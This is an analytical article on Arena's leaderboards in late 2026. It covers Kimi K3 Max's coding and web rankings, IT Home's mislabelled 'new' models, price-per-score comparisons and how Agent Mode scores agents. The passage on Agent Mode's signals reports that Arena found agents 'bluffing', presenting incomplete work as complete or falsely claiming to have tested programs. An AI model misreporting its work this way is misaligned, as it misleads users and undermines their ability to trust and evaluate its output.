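Another likely reason is that voters can spot faults more easily in a web page than in text. They will notice a button that does nothing, but may miss a false statement in a well-written paragraph. Looks probably matter as well. Anthropic credits Sonnet 5.5 with "a sharp eye for design", and that model came third in web development while missing the text top ten. Anthropic also says that one early tester had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt and gave Opus 5.5 the highest score for graphics and polish. However, these are Anthropic's claims about its own products, and none of the published figures show how much voters care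 about design compared with working code.

The usual explanation for the close scores on the text leaderboard is that most chat prompts are too easy. If both answers are correct and clear, people vote by taste, and their differing tastes partly cancel out. This is plausible but hard to confirm. Arena started counting votes from direct chats in May, which brought in longer and harder prompts, but in early September the top ten models were still within 15 points of each other. Either those prompts were still too easy for the best models, or easy prompts are not the main reason the scores are so close.

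### Why a February model is still near the top

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI. In week 42, its high version ranked third in text with a score of 1504 ±3. That was level with Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, and 3 points behind Opus 5.5.

Some newer Opus models scored lower than Opus 4.6. In early September, Opus 5 at the high setting was 12 points behind it, with a margin of ±6. In mid-November, Opus 4.8 at the high setting ranked 27th with 1482 points, 21 behind Opus 4.6.

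Opus 4.6 scored 1504 from 58,968 votes in IT Home's July table, and the same from 79,415 votes in October. The 20,000 or so votes added in between, many of them from battles with newer models, would therefore also give a score of about 1504. This means that old votes are not keeping the score high, and that people still like the model's answers as much as before.

The newer models look stronger on benchmarks. Fable 5 scores 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 (interval 152.3 to 163.1) in another of Epoch's tables. The intervals overlap and the tables may be different versions, so this is only moderate evidence, but it fits the view that the chat votes don't reflect some of the progress that benchmarks measure.

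Writing style may explain why Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 did not, though this is a guess. Anthropic says that its 5.5 models write more clearly than the previous generation, and that Opus 5.5 puts the important points first and avoids jargon. If Opus 5 was harder to read, chat users would have marked it down even when its answers were better.

### Why OpenAI is missing from the text top ten

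OpenAI had no model in the text top ten in week 42, but it held second and fourth place in web development. In late November, it had four of the top ten models in web development and again had none in text.

The text board did include OpenAI's models. Besides GPT-6 Astra, Arena had added two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, in September. They scored too low for the top ten, which required about 1494 points in week 42.

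The shortfall may be small, because scores on this board are so close together. Kimi K3 Max was sixteenth with 1488, only 6 points behind tenth place. An OpenAI model at the edge of the top ten, 13 points behind Opus 5.5, would still win 48% of battles between the two.

OpenAI's models also did better on programming questions. GPT-6.1 Sol was eighth in the coding category with 1545 ±20, and GPT-6 Astra was ninth with 1542 ±12. Both were statistically tied with second place. Any real weakness OpenAI's models have in chat is probably outside programming.

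Tone is one possible reason OpenAI is not in the top ten. Arena's style control adjusts for length and formatting, but not for whether an answer sounds warm, blunt or dull. A slight preference for the way Claude or Gemini writes would be enough to keep OpenAI out. This is conjecture, and testing it would require a breakdown of votes by type of prompt.

### Harder prompts

Arena has tried to distinguish between strong models by giving harder prompts more weight or their own rankings. Besides the direct-chat votes and the full-stack leaderboard, it has a leaderboard for expert prompts, to which it added OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

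There is little evidence on whether models rank differently on expert prompts. An AI-written summary of Arena's category results on the site traeai describes GPT-5.5 as exceptionally good at expert tasks and mathematics, and Claude Opus 4.7 as excellent in nearly every major category. If that is right, OpenAI would do better in the expert ranking than on the text board. But the summary is undated, and both models are older than the ones that led in October.

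The coding category is a better-documented example of how the rankings change when Arena narrows the prompts. Opus 5.5 drops from second to fifth, Kimi K3 Max rises from sixteenth to tenth, and two OpenAI models enter the top ten. But only 11 points separate second place from tenth, so most of these changes mean little.

A narrower category also has fewer votes. Only 1,444 of Opus 5.5's battles counted as coding, and its margin of error there was ±16, twice that on the text board. If one battle in twenty involved an expert prompt, the model would have had about 310 such votes in week 42 and a margin of error of nearly ±40. The score gaps between models would then have to be much larger on expert prompts than in ordinary chat for the ranking to separate them.

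## Kimi K3 Max in tenth place for coding

Kimi K3 Max ranked tenth in the coding category in week 42. It had first reached the top ten in July and had ranked as high as sixth in September, although DoNews reported the week 42 result as the model breaking into the top ten.

### Three reports of the same entry

杨's headline on DoNews said Kimi had stormed into the coding top ten, and the page's summary called it the model's first time there. The article, like IT Home's digest, says only that Kimi was "stably" in the top ten for the first time. But IT Home had already reported Kimi's first entry in week 29, in mid-July, and a week later Daily News' *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* also reported an entry. Kimi was therefore reported as entering the top ten three times in about three months, though it may have stayed there since July.

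| Week | Coding | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (13–19 July) | 10th, 1529 ±22 | 9th, 1486 ±11 | 1st, 1679 |
| 30 (20–26 July) | 8th, 1530 | 11th, 1485 | 1st |
| 36 (31 August – 6 September) | 6th, 1542 ±9 | 12th, 1489 ±5 | 5th, 1674 ±11 |
| 42 (12–18 October) | 10th, 1540 ±7 | 16th, 1488 ±5 | 14th, 1654 |
| 46 (9–15 November) | no table | 20th, 1487 ±4 | 19th, 1658 ±6 |
| 47 (16–22 November) | no table | 22nd, 1488 ±4 | 22nd, 1659 ±6 |

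Kimi's places in weeks 37 to 41 are less certain. The week 42 digest, in NetEase's reprint, marks tenth place as unchanged, which would mean Kimi was also tenth in week 41. However, all 29 rows of the text and coding tables have the same mark. In web development, the digest lists GLM 5.3 Max, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as unchanged in 22nd place, even though a new model had just entered at 19th. GLM could have stayed 22nd only if another model above it left or fell behind it in the same week, so "unchanged" may be what IT Home prints when it has no comparison.

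The dates when rivals arrived make a long absence from the top ten unlikely. Nine models were ahead of Kimi in week 42. Five of them had also been ahead of it in week 36, and the other four were new: Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 joined the text board on 25 September and Argon on 30 September. Before those two arrived, Kimi was probably eighth or better. It may have spent a week in eleventh place in October, since Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro was only 1 point behind it.

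A name change may have added to the confusion. The model appeared as "kimi-k3" in week 29 and as "kimi-k3-max" in week 31, when IT Home called it a new entry on the text board. Its score of 1485 was the same as Kimi K3's the week before, so this was almost certainly the same entry under a new label. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.6's label changed from "thinking" to "high" in August, Daily News' *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions* counted it as new. Even if Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Max were separate entries, the Max version was already sixth in coding by early September.

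### How a steady score loses places

Between weeks 36 and 42, Kimi fell four places in coding but lost only 2 points. The four new models all rank above it, and none of the models that ranked below it in September has overtaken it.

The Bradley-Terry fit predicts that Kimi will lose slightly more than half its battles against a higher-scoring model, and Kimi's score falls only if it loses more often than that. A stronger newcomer therefore does not lower Kimi's score just by joining, and a steady score means that Kimi did about as well against the newcomers as the scores predicted.

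The score needed for tenth place rose from 1529 in week 29 to 1533 in week 36 and 1540 in week 42. Kimi's July score would have ranked about 25th in October.

Small changes in score can move a model many places because the scores are so close together. In week 42, only 16 points separated tenth place from 29th. GLM 5.3 Flash, a small and very cheap model from Z.ai, was ninth in IT Home's week 36 table with 1534 ±17 and 27th in week 42 with 1525 ±8. It fell 18 places after its score dropped by 9 points, which was well within its September margin of error.

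On the text board, where Kimi's record covers a longer period, its score stayed between 1485 and 1489 in every week in the table, while its rank fell from ninth to 22nd. In week 47, IT Home wrote that Kimi had risen one place on the text board and three in web development, but the site's own tables show that Kimi fell two places and three, respectively.

### Is tenth place a tie for first?

The table below lists the top eleven models for coding. The last two columns compare each model directly with Kimi, using the same method as the earlier test of Argon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

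| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | 95% interval | Lead over Kimi | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1562 ±17 | 1,233 | 1545–1579 | 22 ±18 | Yes |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5 (high) | 1551 ±7 | 10,404 | 1544–1558 | 11 ±10 | Yes |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1550 ±6 | 18,591 | 1544–1556 | 10 ±9 | Yes |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1550 ±6 | 20,617 | 1544–1556 | 10 ±9 | Yes |
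| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1550 ±16 | 1,444 | 1534–1566 | 10 ±17 | No |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1548 ±5 | 23,351 | 1543–1553 | 8 ±9 | No |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1546 ±6 | 18,816 | 1540–1552 | 6 ±9 | No |
| 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 1545 ±20 | 911 | 1525–1565 | 5 ±21 | No |
| 9 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1542 ±12 | 2,424 | 1530–1554 | 2 ±14 | No |
| 10 | Kimi K3 Max | 1540 ±7 | 7,775 | 1533–1547 | | |
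| 11 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 1539 ±18 | 1,107 | 1521–1557 | −1 ±19 | No |

Kimi ties for first under Arena's ranking rule because no other model's interval begins above 1547, where Kimi's ends. The closest is Argon's, which begins at 1545. The same rule puts Kimi's worst possible rank at about 27th, because that many models have intervals reaching above 1533, where Kimi's begins. This range is so wide that it gives very little information about where Kimi belongs.

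The direct comparison is more informative. Four models lead Kimi by more than the margin of error, although three of them only barely do. Claude Fable 5, for example, leads by 11 points, with a margin of error of 9.9.

The two methods disagree because the interval rule in effect adds the two margins together. Fable 5 and Kimi are each at ±7, so their intervals separate only if the gap is more than 14 points. For a gap that large to be pure error, Kimi's score would have to be, for example, 7 points too low and Fable 5's 7 points too high, which is much less likely than either error alone. Two equally good models with these margins would show a gap of 14 points or more about six times in a thousand, whereas a 95% test allows fifty. A gap between 10 and 14 points is therefore a tie under Arena's rule but a real difference in the direct test.

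The three narrow results against Claude models are still weak evidence. Rounding in the printed scores could be enough to reverse any of them. All three also depend on Kimi's score. If the true figure is 1543 instead of 1540, every gap falls below its margin.

Fable 5's lead over Kimi is now clear because it rests on more votes. In week 36 Fable 5 led by 9 points with a margin of error of about ±12, which counted as a tie. The gap has hardly changed since, but the margin of error has shrunk. Claude Opus 5.5 and the older Opus 4.7 (high) both lead Kimi by 10 points, but only Opus 4.7's lead counts as clear, because it has about thirteen times as many coding votes as Opus 5.5.

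These score differences would not be noticeable in use. An 11-point lead means voters should prefer Fable 5 to Kimi 51.6% of the time, and even Argon should win only 53% of its coding battles with Kimi.

### The model and its reception

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means Moonshot lets other people download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has, so most people would pay a company to run it. In July, Moonshot itself charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 accepts about a million tokens at once.

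The July reaction was mostly about the web development board, where Kimi ranked above both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American AI companies were "clearly worried". He argued that their chief executives would have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they saw those models as serious competition.

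Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* went further and said that Kimi had "all but erased" the American lead. That was a fair description for building web pages in July. In chat, Kimi was level with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Fable 5 led Kimi by 21 points, enough to win about 53% of battles. That lead is small but clear, since it exceeds the margin of error of about ±13.

How Moonshot caught up was also disputed. Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said the three had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that Kimi was too good for distillation to explain its performance. His remark is more credible because he works for a competitor of Moonshot,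 but it is an opinion without figures. Arena's votes can't settle the dispute because voters judge answers without knowing how the model was trained.

### From first to fourteenth in web development

Kimi led the web development board for about two weeks. In week 31, Claude Opus 5 at max took first place with 1705 points to Kimi's 1676. A week later, IT Home reported scores of 1686 for Opus 5 and 1675 for Kimi. In early September Kimi ranked fifth, though its score had barely changed, at 1674.

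Kimi K3 Max then lost both places and points, unlike in coding, and by week 42 it was fourteenth with a score of 1654. With its September score it would have tied Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max 0902 for tenth, so newer models account for about five of the nine places it lost and its lower score for the other four.

The decline looks real. Kimi had 4,546 web development votes in week 36 and 22,448 by week 46, when IT Home gave its score as 1658. To produce that score, the votes cast in between would have to put Kimi at about 1654 on their own, 20 points below its September score. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance with this many votes. The whole scale didn't shift either, because Qwen3.8 Max stayed between 1670 and 1672 over the same weeks.

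As with GPT-6 Astra, Kimi's score may be falling because it does worse against the newest models than its overall score implies, and it is being compared with more of them. This is a guess, because published scores don't show which models beat which.

### The other Chinese models

Six Chinese models were in the coding top 30 in week 42, the same number as in July and early September. Four of them ranked well below Kimi and MiMo V2.6 Pro, in 26th to 29th place: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1528 ±11), GLM 5.3 Flash (1525 ±8), Qwen3.7 Max Preview (1524 ±18) and Qwen3.8 Max (1524 ±8). Kimi is clearly ahead of GLM 5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max, but its 12-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is within the ±13 margin, so those two are tied.

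The order was different for web pages, where Alibaba had the two highest-ranked Chinese models. Qwen3.8 Max 0902 was tenth at 1674 and the ordinary Qwen3.8 Max was eleventh at 1672. Eight of the first 22 places went to Chinese models. In late November, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max entered in ninth place with 1751 ±16, 73 points behind the leader. At that gap, voters would prefer the leader's pages about 60% of the time.

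Kimi was the best Chinese model on the text board in October, but it had briefly lost that position in the summer. Qwen3.8 Max entered in fifth place in week 31 with 1496 points, 11 more than Kimi, and IT Home ran headlines celebrating it for two weeks. By week 36 it had fallen to 22nd with 1480 ±6. New models entering the ranking don't explain this fall, because Qwen's score also dropped 17 points from its August high of 1497. Whatever the reason, headlines about a model's first week or two on Arena are an unreliable guide to its later rank.

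Many Chinese models are also far cheaper than their American rivals. In week 42, GLM 5.3 Flash cost $0.06 for input and $0.20 for output. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 67 times as much for input and 100 times as much for output, and voters would be expected to prefer its coding answers to GLM 5.3 Flash's about 54% of the time.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Arena added Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to the web development board on 23 October. Its list price is a third lower than Kimi K3's, at $2 and $10.

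Voters rated Kimi K3.1 Pro higher than Kimi K3 for web pages but not for chat. In mid-November, K3.1 Pro was twelfth in web development with 1687 ±10, while K3 was nineteenth with 1658 ±6. The 29-point gap is well outside the combined margin of ±12. On the text board, K3.1 Pro had 1485 ±10 and K3 had 1487 ±4. A week later, K3.1 Pro ranked 29th in text, 6 points behind K3, which is still a tie.

The same thing happened at Anthropic, where Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both scored below the older Opus 4.6 in chat. Training a model mainly for programming and agent work may do little to improve how people rate it in chat.

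### Points behind and months behind

How far the Chinese models trail the leader varies by category. In week 42, voters were expected to prefer the leading model to Kimi K3 Max 53% of the time in coding, 55% on the text board and 71% in web development.

Other analysts measure the gap by how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open-weight models are now. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, did this with Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). By his calculation, on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

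In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months, but only for cybersecurity. Part of the difference may be that the estimate came out a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on Arena, and part may be that open-weight developers have concentrated on other skills. Raschka's comparison leaves out unreleased closed models, so the gap to the best existing models is probably larger.

Arena's scores can be converted into months in the same way, but the lag is very different for text and web development. On the text board, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was still 16 points (±6) ahead of Kimi K3 Max in October, so Kimi was more than eight months behind. In web development, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1687 in mid-November, almost exactly what Claude Opus 5 at max had scored in early September. Opus 5 took first place at the end of July and lost it in the first week of September,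 so Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two and a half to three and a half months behind, which agrees well with Raschka's figure.

Kimi trails the leaders by fewer points in chat than in web development, but by more months. This is because the top score in web development rose by about 50 points a month between early August and mid-October, while the top score in chat has risen by less than 3 points a month since February. At those rates, the top score takes less than a month to rise 37 points in web development and more than a year in chat.

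This also explains most of the difference between chat votes and test suites. The newest models have improved quickly on the many long, difficult tasks in suites such as Artificial Analysis's, so an open-weight model can be far behind in score but only a few months behind in time. Chat votes barely reflect that improvement, so they make even recent models look many months behind.

The web development votes give about the same gap as Raschka's three months. They come from users with their own requests, which no developer can prepare for exactly. This is some evidence against the possible objection that Raschka's figure is too flattering because open-weight developers train their models to do well on known tests.

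For many buyers, the size of the gap matters less than the price of closing it. On its web development page for 4 December, Arena (2026) recommended DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for everyday use, calling it "near-frontier" at a tenth of the price. "Near-frontier" is generous, since the model was 166 points behind first place in late November, a gap at which voters would prefer the leader's pages 72% of the time. But its list price was less than a fiftieth of the leader's.

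## The three models reported as new

IT Home reported three models as new in the rankings for week 42: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at the medium reasoning setting, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, and FLUX.2 flex, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs. All three had been on Arena before, and FLUX.2 flex had been there for more than ten months.

### What the models are

Gemini 3.5 Flash belongs to Google's line of smaller, cheaper models. It ranked 30th on the text board with 1476 points. Google had already released two successors, which joined Arena in August and September. The newer one, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high, led 3.5 Flash by 21 points in week 42, so voters should prefer it about 53% of the time.

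Xiaomi, best known for phones and electric cars, has had MiMo models on Arena since December 2025. MiMo V2.6 Pro accepts about a million tokens at once. In week 42 it ranked 26th in text with a score of 1480 ±9, 11th in coding, and 19th in web development with a score of 1629. The smaller MiMo V2.6 Flash ranked three places higher in web development.

FLUX.2 flex makes pictures from written descriptions by starting with random noise and refining it in steps. According to Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]*, a page for software developers, customers can adjust the number of steps and how closely the picture follows the prompt, and can have the prompt expanded into a fuller description first. Cloudflare recommends the model for commercial production and for pictures with a lot of text. Arena's label doesn't list the settings it used, so customers who use different ones may get better or worse pictures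 than the voters saw.

### Earlier dates in Arena's changelog

Arena's changelog gives an earlier date for each of the three. IT Home also named a fourth new model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, in its section on web development, but listed only the other three in its introduction.

| Model | First listed | Leaderboard | Time before week 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 flex | 1 December 2025 | Image generation and editing | 45 weeks |
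| Gemini 3.5 Flash (no setting named) | 19 May 2026 | Text and code | 21 weeks |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 September 2026 | Web development | 3 weeks |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (high) | 14 October 2026 | Agent | During the week |

Claude Haiku 5.5 is therefore the only one of the four that was clearly new to Arena that week.

The changelog has gaps. It omits the addition of MiMo V2.6 Pro to the text board, where the model had 4,069 votes in week 42, and of Claude Haiku 5.5 to the web development board. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a model was absent, though an early entry is much stronger evidence that it was already there.

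IT Home lists MiMo as new but marks its text rank as unchanged. The full digest, reprinted by NetEase, describes MiMo as new only in web development, which partly explains the apparent contradiction, since "new" can mean new to one ranking. On DoNews, 杨 repeated the list of three new models but ended the article after the text board, so MiMo appears there as new and then as unchanged, without explanation.

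### What Arena added that week

Arena recorded these additions between 12 and 18 October:

| Date | Models | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Qwen3.8 Max, Claude Fable 5.1 (high), Claude Opus 5 (high), Claude Opus 5.5 (medium), GPT-6 Astra (max), GPT-6.1 Sol (max), GPT-6 Sol (max), GPT-6 Luna (max) | Search |
| 13 October | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Text and web development |
| 14 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 (high), Muse Wonder (max) | Agent |
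| 15 October | MiMo V2.6 Pro, MiMo V2.6 Flash | Agent |
| 16 October | beam-1.0 | Agent and web development |
| 18 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max), version of 17 October | Web development |

Most of these fifteen entries are models that Arena already ranked elsewhere. Apart from new settings of existing models, only four appear for the first time: Claude Haiku 5.5, Meta's Muse Wonder, beam-1.0 and the new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. None of them is among the three that IT Home reported as new. Muse Wonder became the most important of the four for the text board, ranking third by mid-November.

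MiMo V2.6 Pro joined the agent leaderboard during the week, but that probably isn't why IT Home called it new. MiMo V2.6 Flash joined the same leaderboard on the same day, and IT Home marked Flash's web development rank as unchanged.

A model that Arena lists as "added" isn't always new to the board. The changelog lists Muse Spark 1.3 as added to text and web development on 13 October, but Arena had already recorded adding it to web development on 8 September and to text on 13 September. Arena may have removed the model and put it back, or announced it twice.

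### Why IT Home called old models new

Arena's minimum number of votes can't explain the mismatch, because its changelog lists the dates the models joined the leaderboards, which came after any wait for votes.

Gemini 3.5 Flash may have been reported as new because its label changed. Arena's May entry gives no reasoning setting, so "medium" could be a separate, later entry or a fuller name for the same one. IT Home had earlier counted Kimi K3 as new after a similar change. A label change would not explain MiMo V2.6 Pro or FLUX.2 flex, which had the same names in October as when Arena first listed them.

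The best explanation for Gemini 3.5 Flash being reported as new is that IT Home works from a list that stops at 30th place. In its late November digest, the lowest rank it gave was 30th on each of the text, web development and agent boards. The same digest reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had left the text list. That model had been 27th a week earlier, and three new models had since entered above it. Those three alone would push it down to 30th, and one more model overtaking it would put it below the cutoff.

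Claude Opus 4.8 is more likely to have been 31st or a little lower than to have been removed from the board. Arena does sometimes retire models, but the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were still listed, and GLM 5.3 Max, which had been one place behind Opus 4.8 with the same printed score, was now 30th.

Gemini 3.5 Flash fits this explanation well because it entered in 30th place, the last one visible. GLM 5.3 Max was three places higher with only 2 more points, so a change of a point or less could have moved Gemini from 31st to 30th.

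The number of votes would help settle whether "medium" was also a new entry. An entry from May would probably have had tens of thousands of votes by October, since GLM 5.3 Max had collected 20,049 in about two months. But IT Home's table includes only Chinese models below tenth place, so it gives neither votes nor a margin of error for Gemini.

FLUX.2 flex may also have been reported as new because it crossed a cut-off. An old model can return to a shortened list if its score rises or a model above it disappears. Arena recorded no additions to its image boards that week, so no new model pushed it down. This explanation is uncertain, but a threshold or a new name fits even less well, because Arena had listed the model under the same label since December.

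MiMo's web development entry is harder to explain this way. It was 19th with 1629 points, and the model in 22nd place had 1622. If scores continued to fall at that rate, 30th place would have been at about 1603. MiMo would then have had to gain more than 25 points in a week to jump from below 30th to 19th, which is unlikely for a model that had already been on the board for three weeks.

A simpler reading is that MiMo was already on the list and moved into the top 20. IT Home's introduction says the model entered the web development top 20 for the first time, but the later section describes this as its first appearance on the board. Alternatively, IT Home may have missed MiMo in its earlier snapshots, or Arena may have removed and relisted it without recording the change.

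IT Home's reports of new models are often more accurate than this. In early September, it named two newcomers to the text board, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Arena had added both that week. It also named four in web development, of which Arena had added one that week and three the week before. The timing of IT Home's snapshot can easily explain a delay of a few days, but not one of three weeks or more.

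A cut-off also means the same model can be "new" more than once. MiMo V2.6 Pro was 26th in text in October, but by mid-November it had dropped out of IT Home's list of Chinese models, which ended with GLM 5.3 Max in 28th place with a score of 1482. If MiMo gained a few points and returned to the list, IT Home might well report it as new again.

### What MiMo's price adds to its rank

MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked 26th in text but was by far the cheapest of the models for which IT Home listed both text scores and prices. It cost $0.44 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked first, cost 4.5 times as much for input and 11.5 times as much for output, even at its introductory price.

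Argon led MiMo by 45 points, with a margin of error of about ±13. The predicted preference rate is:

P(Argon preferred to MiMo) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−45/400)) = 56.4%

With the margin of error, the rate is between about 55% and 58%. If a quarter of the votes are ties, Argon would win about 44 of 100 battles against MiMo, lose 31 and tie 25. Voters would therefore like MiMo's answer at least as much as Argon's in about 56 of 100 battles.

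The next table compares five models on the text board. The cost column gives the price of 1,000 exchanges, each with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Model | Text score | Price | Cost of 1,000 exchanges | Preference for Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1525 ±9 | $2 / $10 | $12.00 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1497 ±5 | $0.75 / $3.75 | $4.50 | 54% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1483 ±5 | $2 / $6 | $8.00 | 56% |
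| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 1480 ±9 | $0.44 / $0.87 | $1.31 | 56% |
| GLM 5.3 Max | 1478 ±5 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $5.80 | 57% |

Price is most useful for choosing between tied models. MiMo was statistically tied with Qwen3.8 Max and GLM 5.3 Max, but on these assumptions Qwen cost six times as much and GLM more than four times as much.

MiMo, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon were the three models worth considering in week 42 for someone who cared only about text score and price per token. Every other model with a listed price scored lower and cost more than at least one of these three. All seven Claude entries in the top ten, for example, scored below Argon and cost at least twice as much.

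Switching from MiMo to Argon would cost an extra $10.69 per 1,000 exchanges. Voters would prefer the new answer in about 440 cases and the old one in about 310, a net gain of roughly 130 preferred answers. Each of those would cost about 8 cents, or about 18 cents at Argon's standard price. That is negligible for a person asking a few questions a day, but a company that handles millions of routine requests might reasonably choose MiMo.

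This calculation assumes that both models write equally long answers. If MiMo writes more, including any hidden reasoning that customers pay for, its advantage shrinks, but it would have to write more than eleven times as much as Argon for its output to cost the same. A preference vote also doesn't show how serious the losing answer's faults were, and one harmful mistake could cost far more than 8 cents.

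MiMo's value depends heavily on the task. In coding, Argon's 23-point lead over MiMo was within the margin of error of about ±25, so the case for MiMo is at least as strong as in chat. In web development, MiMo was 184 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, which implies that voters would prefer the Claude model's pages about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 cost 9 times as much for input and 23 times as much for output, but users would notice the difference in web development.

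Cheaper models also beat MiMo V2.6 Pro at building web pages. In mid-November, IT Home gave these figures:

| Model | Web development score | Price | Lead over MiMo V2.6 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max), version of 17 October | 1664 ±7 | $0.15 / $0.60 | 39 ±11 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1638 ±8 | $0.14 / $0.28 | 13 ±11 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 1625 ±8 | $0.43 / $0.87 | |

Both leads are larger than their margins of error, though MiMo V2.6 Flash's is only slightly larger. Xiaomi's smaller model therefore looks like a better choice for web pages than its Pro model, and it costs about a third as much.

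## The agent rankings and the Alignment Index

Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's chat ranking in week 42, but it does less well on long tasks. 杨 reported that in late November it was eleventh on Arena's agent ranking and Claude Fable 5.2 was first. Anthropic probably led the agent ranking in week 42 too. Arena had just changed two of the measures used in that ranking, one of them on the first day of that week, so October's scores are hard to compare with the summer's.

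### How Agent Mode works

The agent board draws on Agent Mode, a part of the site where users give a model a whole job, such as building a website or planning a product launch. The model plans the job and carries it out with tools, including web search, image generation, files and a command line on an isolated computer. Arena calls the model the orchestrator because it decides which tools to use.

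Arena (2026) explains on its help page that the user works with a single model, sometimes for hundreds of turns, rather than comparing two answers. The site picks the model at random and keeps its name hidden even after the user gives feedback.

In one week around the board's launch in June, Arena counted 160,480 agent tasks. Writing and debugging code made up about a quarter of them, while research, planning, and work with images or video each made up about a tenth. Three quarters of sessions used at least one tool, and 41% used the command line. The average session had about 16 tool calls.

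All the models run inside Arena's own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but results may differ in other harnesses. In September, Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness for coding and found that the harness can change the cost a lot even when success rates are similar.

### The five signals

The board opened with five signals:

| Signal | How Arena scored it in June 2026 |
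|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was approve or disapprove |
| Praise against complaint | Whether the user's messages about a task held more explicit praise than complaint |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the model's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the model needed before one worked, after an error of its own |
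| Tool hallucination | Whether the model tried to use a tool that does not exist |

Bash is the program that runs the model's commands. A model that gave up after an error got an extra penalty. If a model garbled the name of a real tool, that counted as inventing a tool.

Confirmed success, praise and steerability all depend on what the user notices. If a model falsely claims to have tested a program and the user believes it, the user may well click approve. Arena found cases like this in its June data, where an agent presented incomplete work as complete, and called the behavior "bluffing". Confirmed success also requires a click, so it misses users who leave in annoyance without clicking anything.

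### Causal tracing

Arena turns the signals into scores with a method it calls causal tracing, which treats the sessions as a large randomised trial. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of users and jobs, so a difference in average results should come from the models. If users chose their own models, they might give the hardest jobs to the best model, making it look worse than it is.

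When only the orchestrator varies, as it did at launch, the effect of model m on one signal comes down to:

effect(m) = average outcome in m's sessions − mean of all the models' average outcomes

Arena usually weights the models equally in the second term, however many sessions each has had. The averages themselves are weighted towards recent sessions:

average outcome = Σ(weight × outcome) / Σ(weight)

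Arena designed the method for agents with several interchangeable parts, so the method could also estimate the effect of changing the tools or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives).

Suppose three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks. The mean is 50%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model joins and succeeds 70% of the time, the mean rises to 55% and the older models' effects fall to +5, −5 and −15, although none of them has become worse. Arena warns users about this. But the newcomer lowers all the older models' effects equally, so it can't change their order, and ranks among the same models are easier to compare over time than the percentages.

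The overall score is the plain average of the signals. With five signals, a model that gains 10 points on one of them gains 2 points overall. Although the signals have equal weights, those on which models differ more have more influence on the ranking. If models differ by 20 points in confirmed success but only 1 point in invented tools, confirmed success will largely decide the order.

Random assignment makes all of one model's sessions comparable with all of another's, but it doesn't do the same for only the sessions in which something went wrong. A strong model may make mistakes only on very hard jobs, while a weak one also makes them on easy jobs, so comparing how well the two recover means comparing hard jobs with easy ones. Steerability and bash recovery both had this problem.

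A smaller complication is that Arena may switch to a different model partway through a session if a response is likely to fail. Unless Arena counts these cases against the first model, that model's score would leave out some of its failures.

### Steerability and bash change

Arena changed the steerability score on 30 September, the day Argon joined the leaderboard. The old version measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. A model therefore had more chances to pass if it made more mistakes, and it earned nothing for getting things right the first time.

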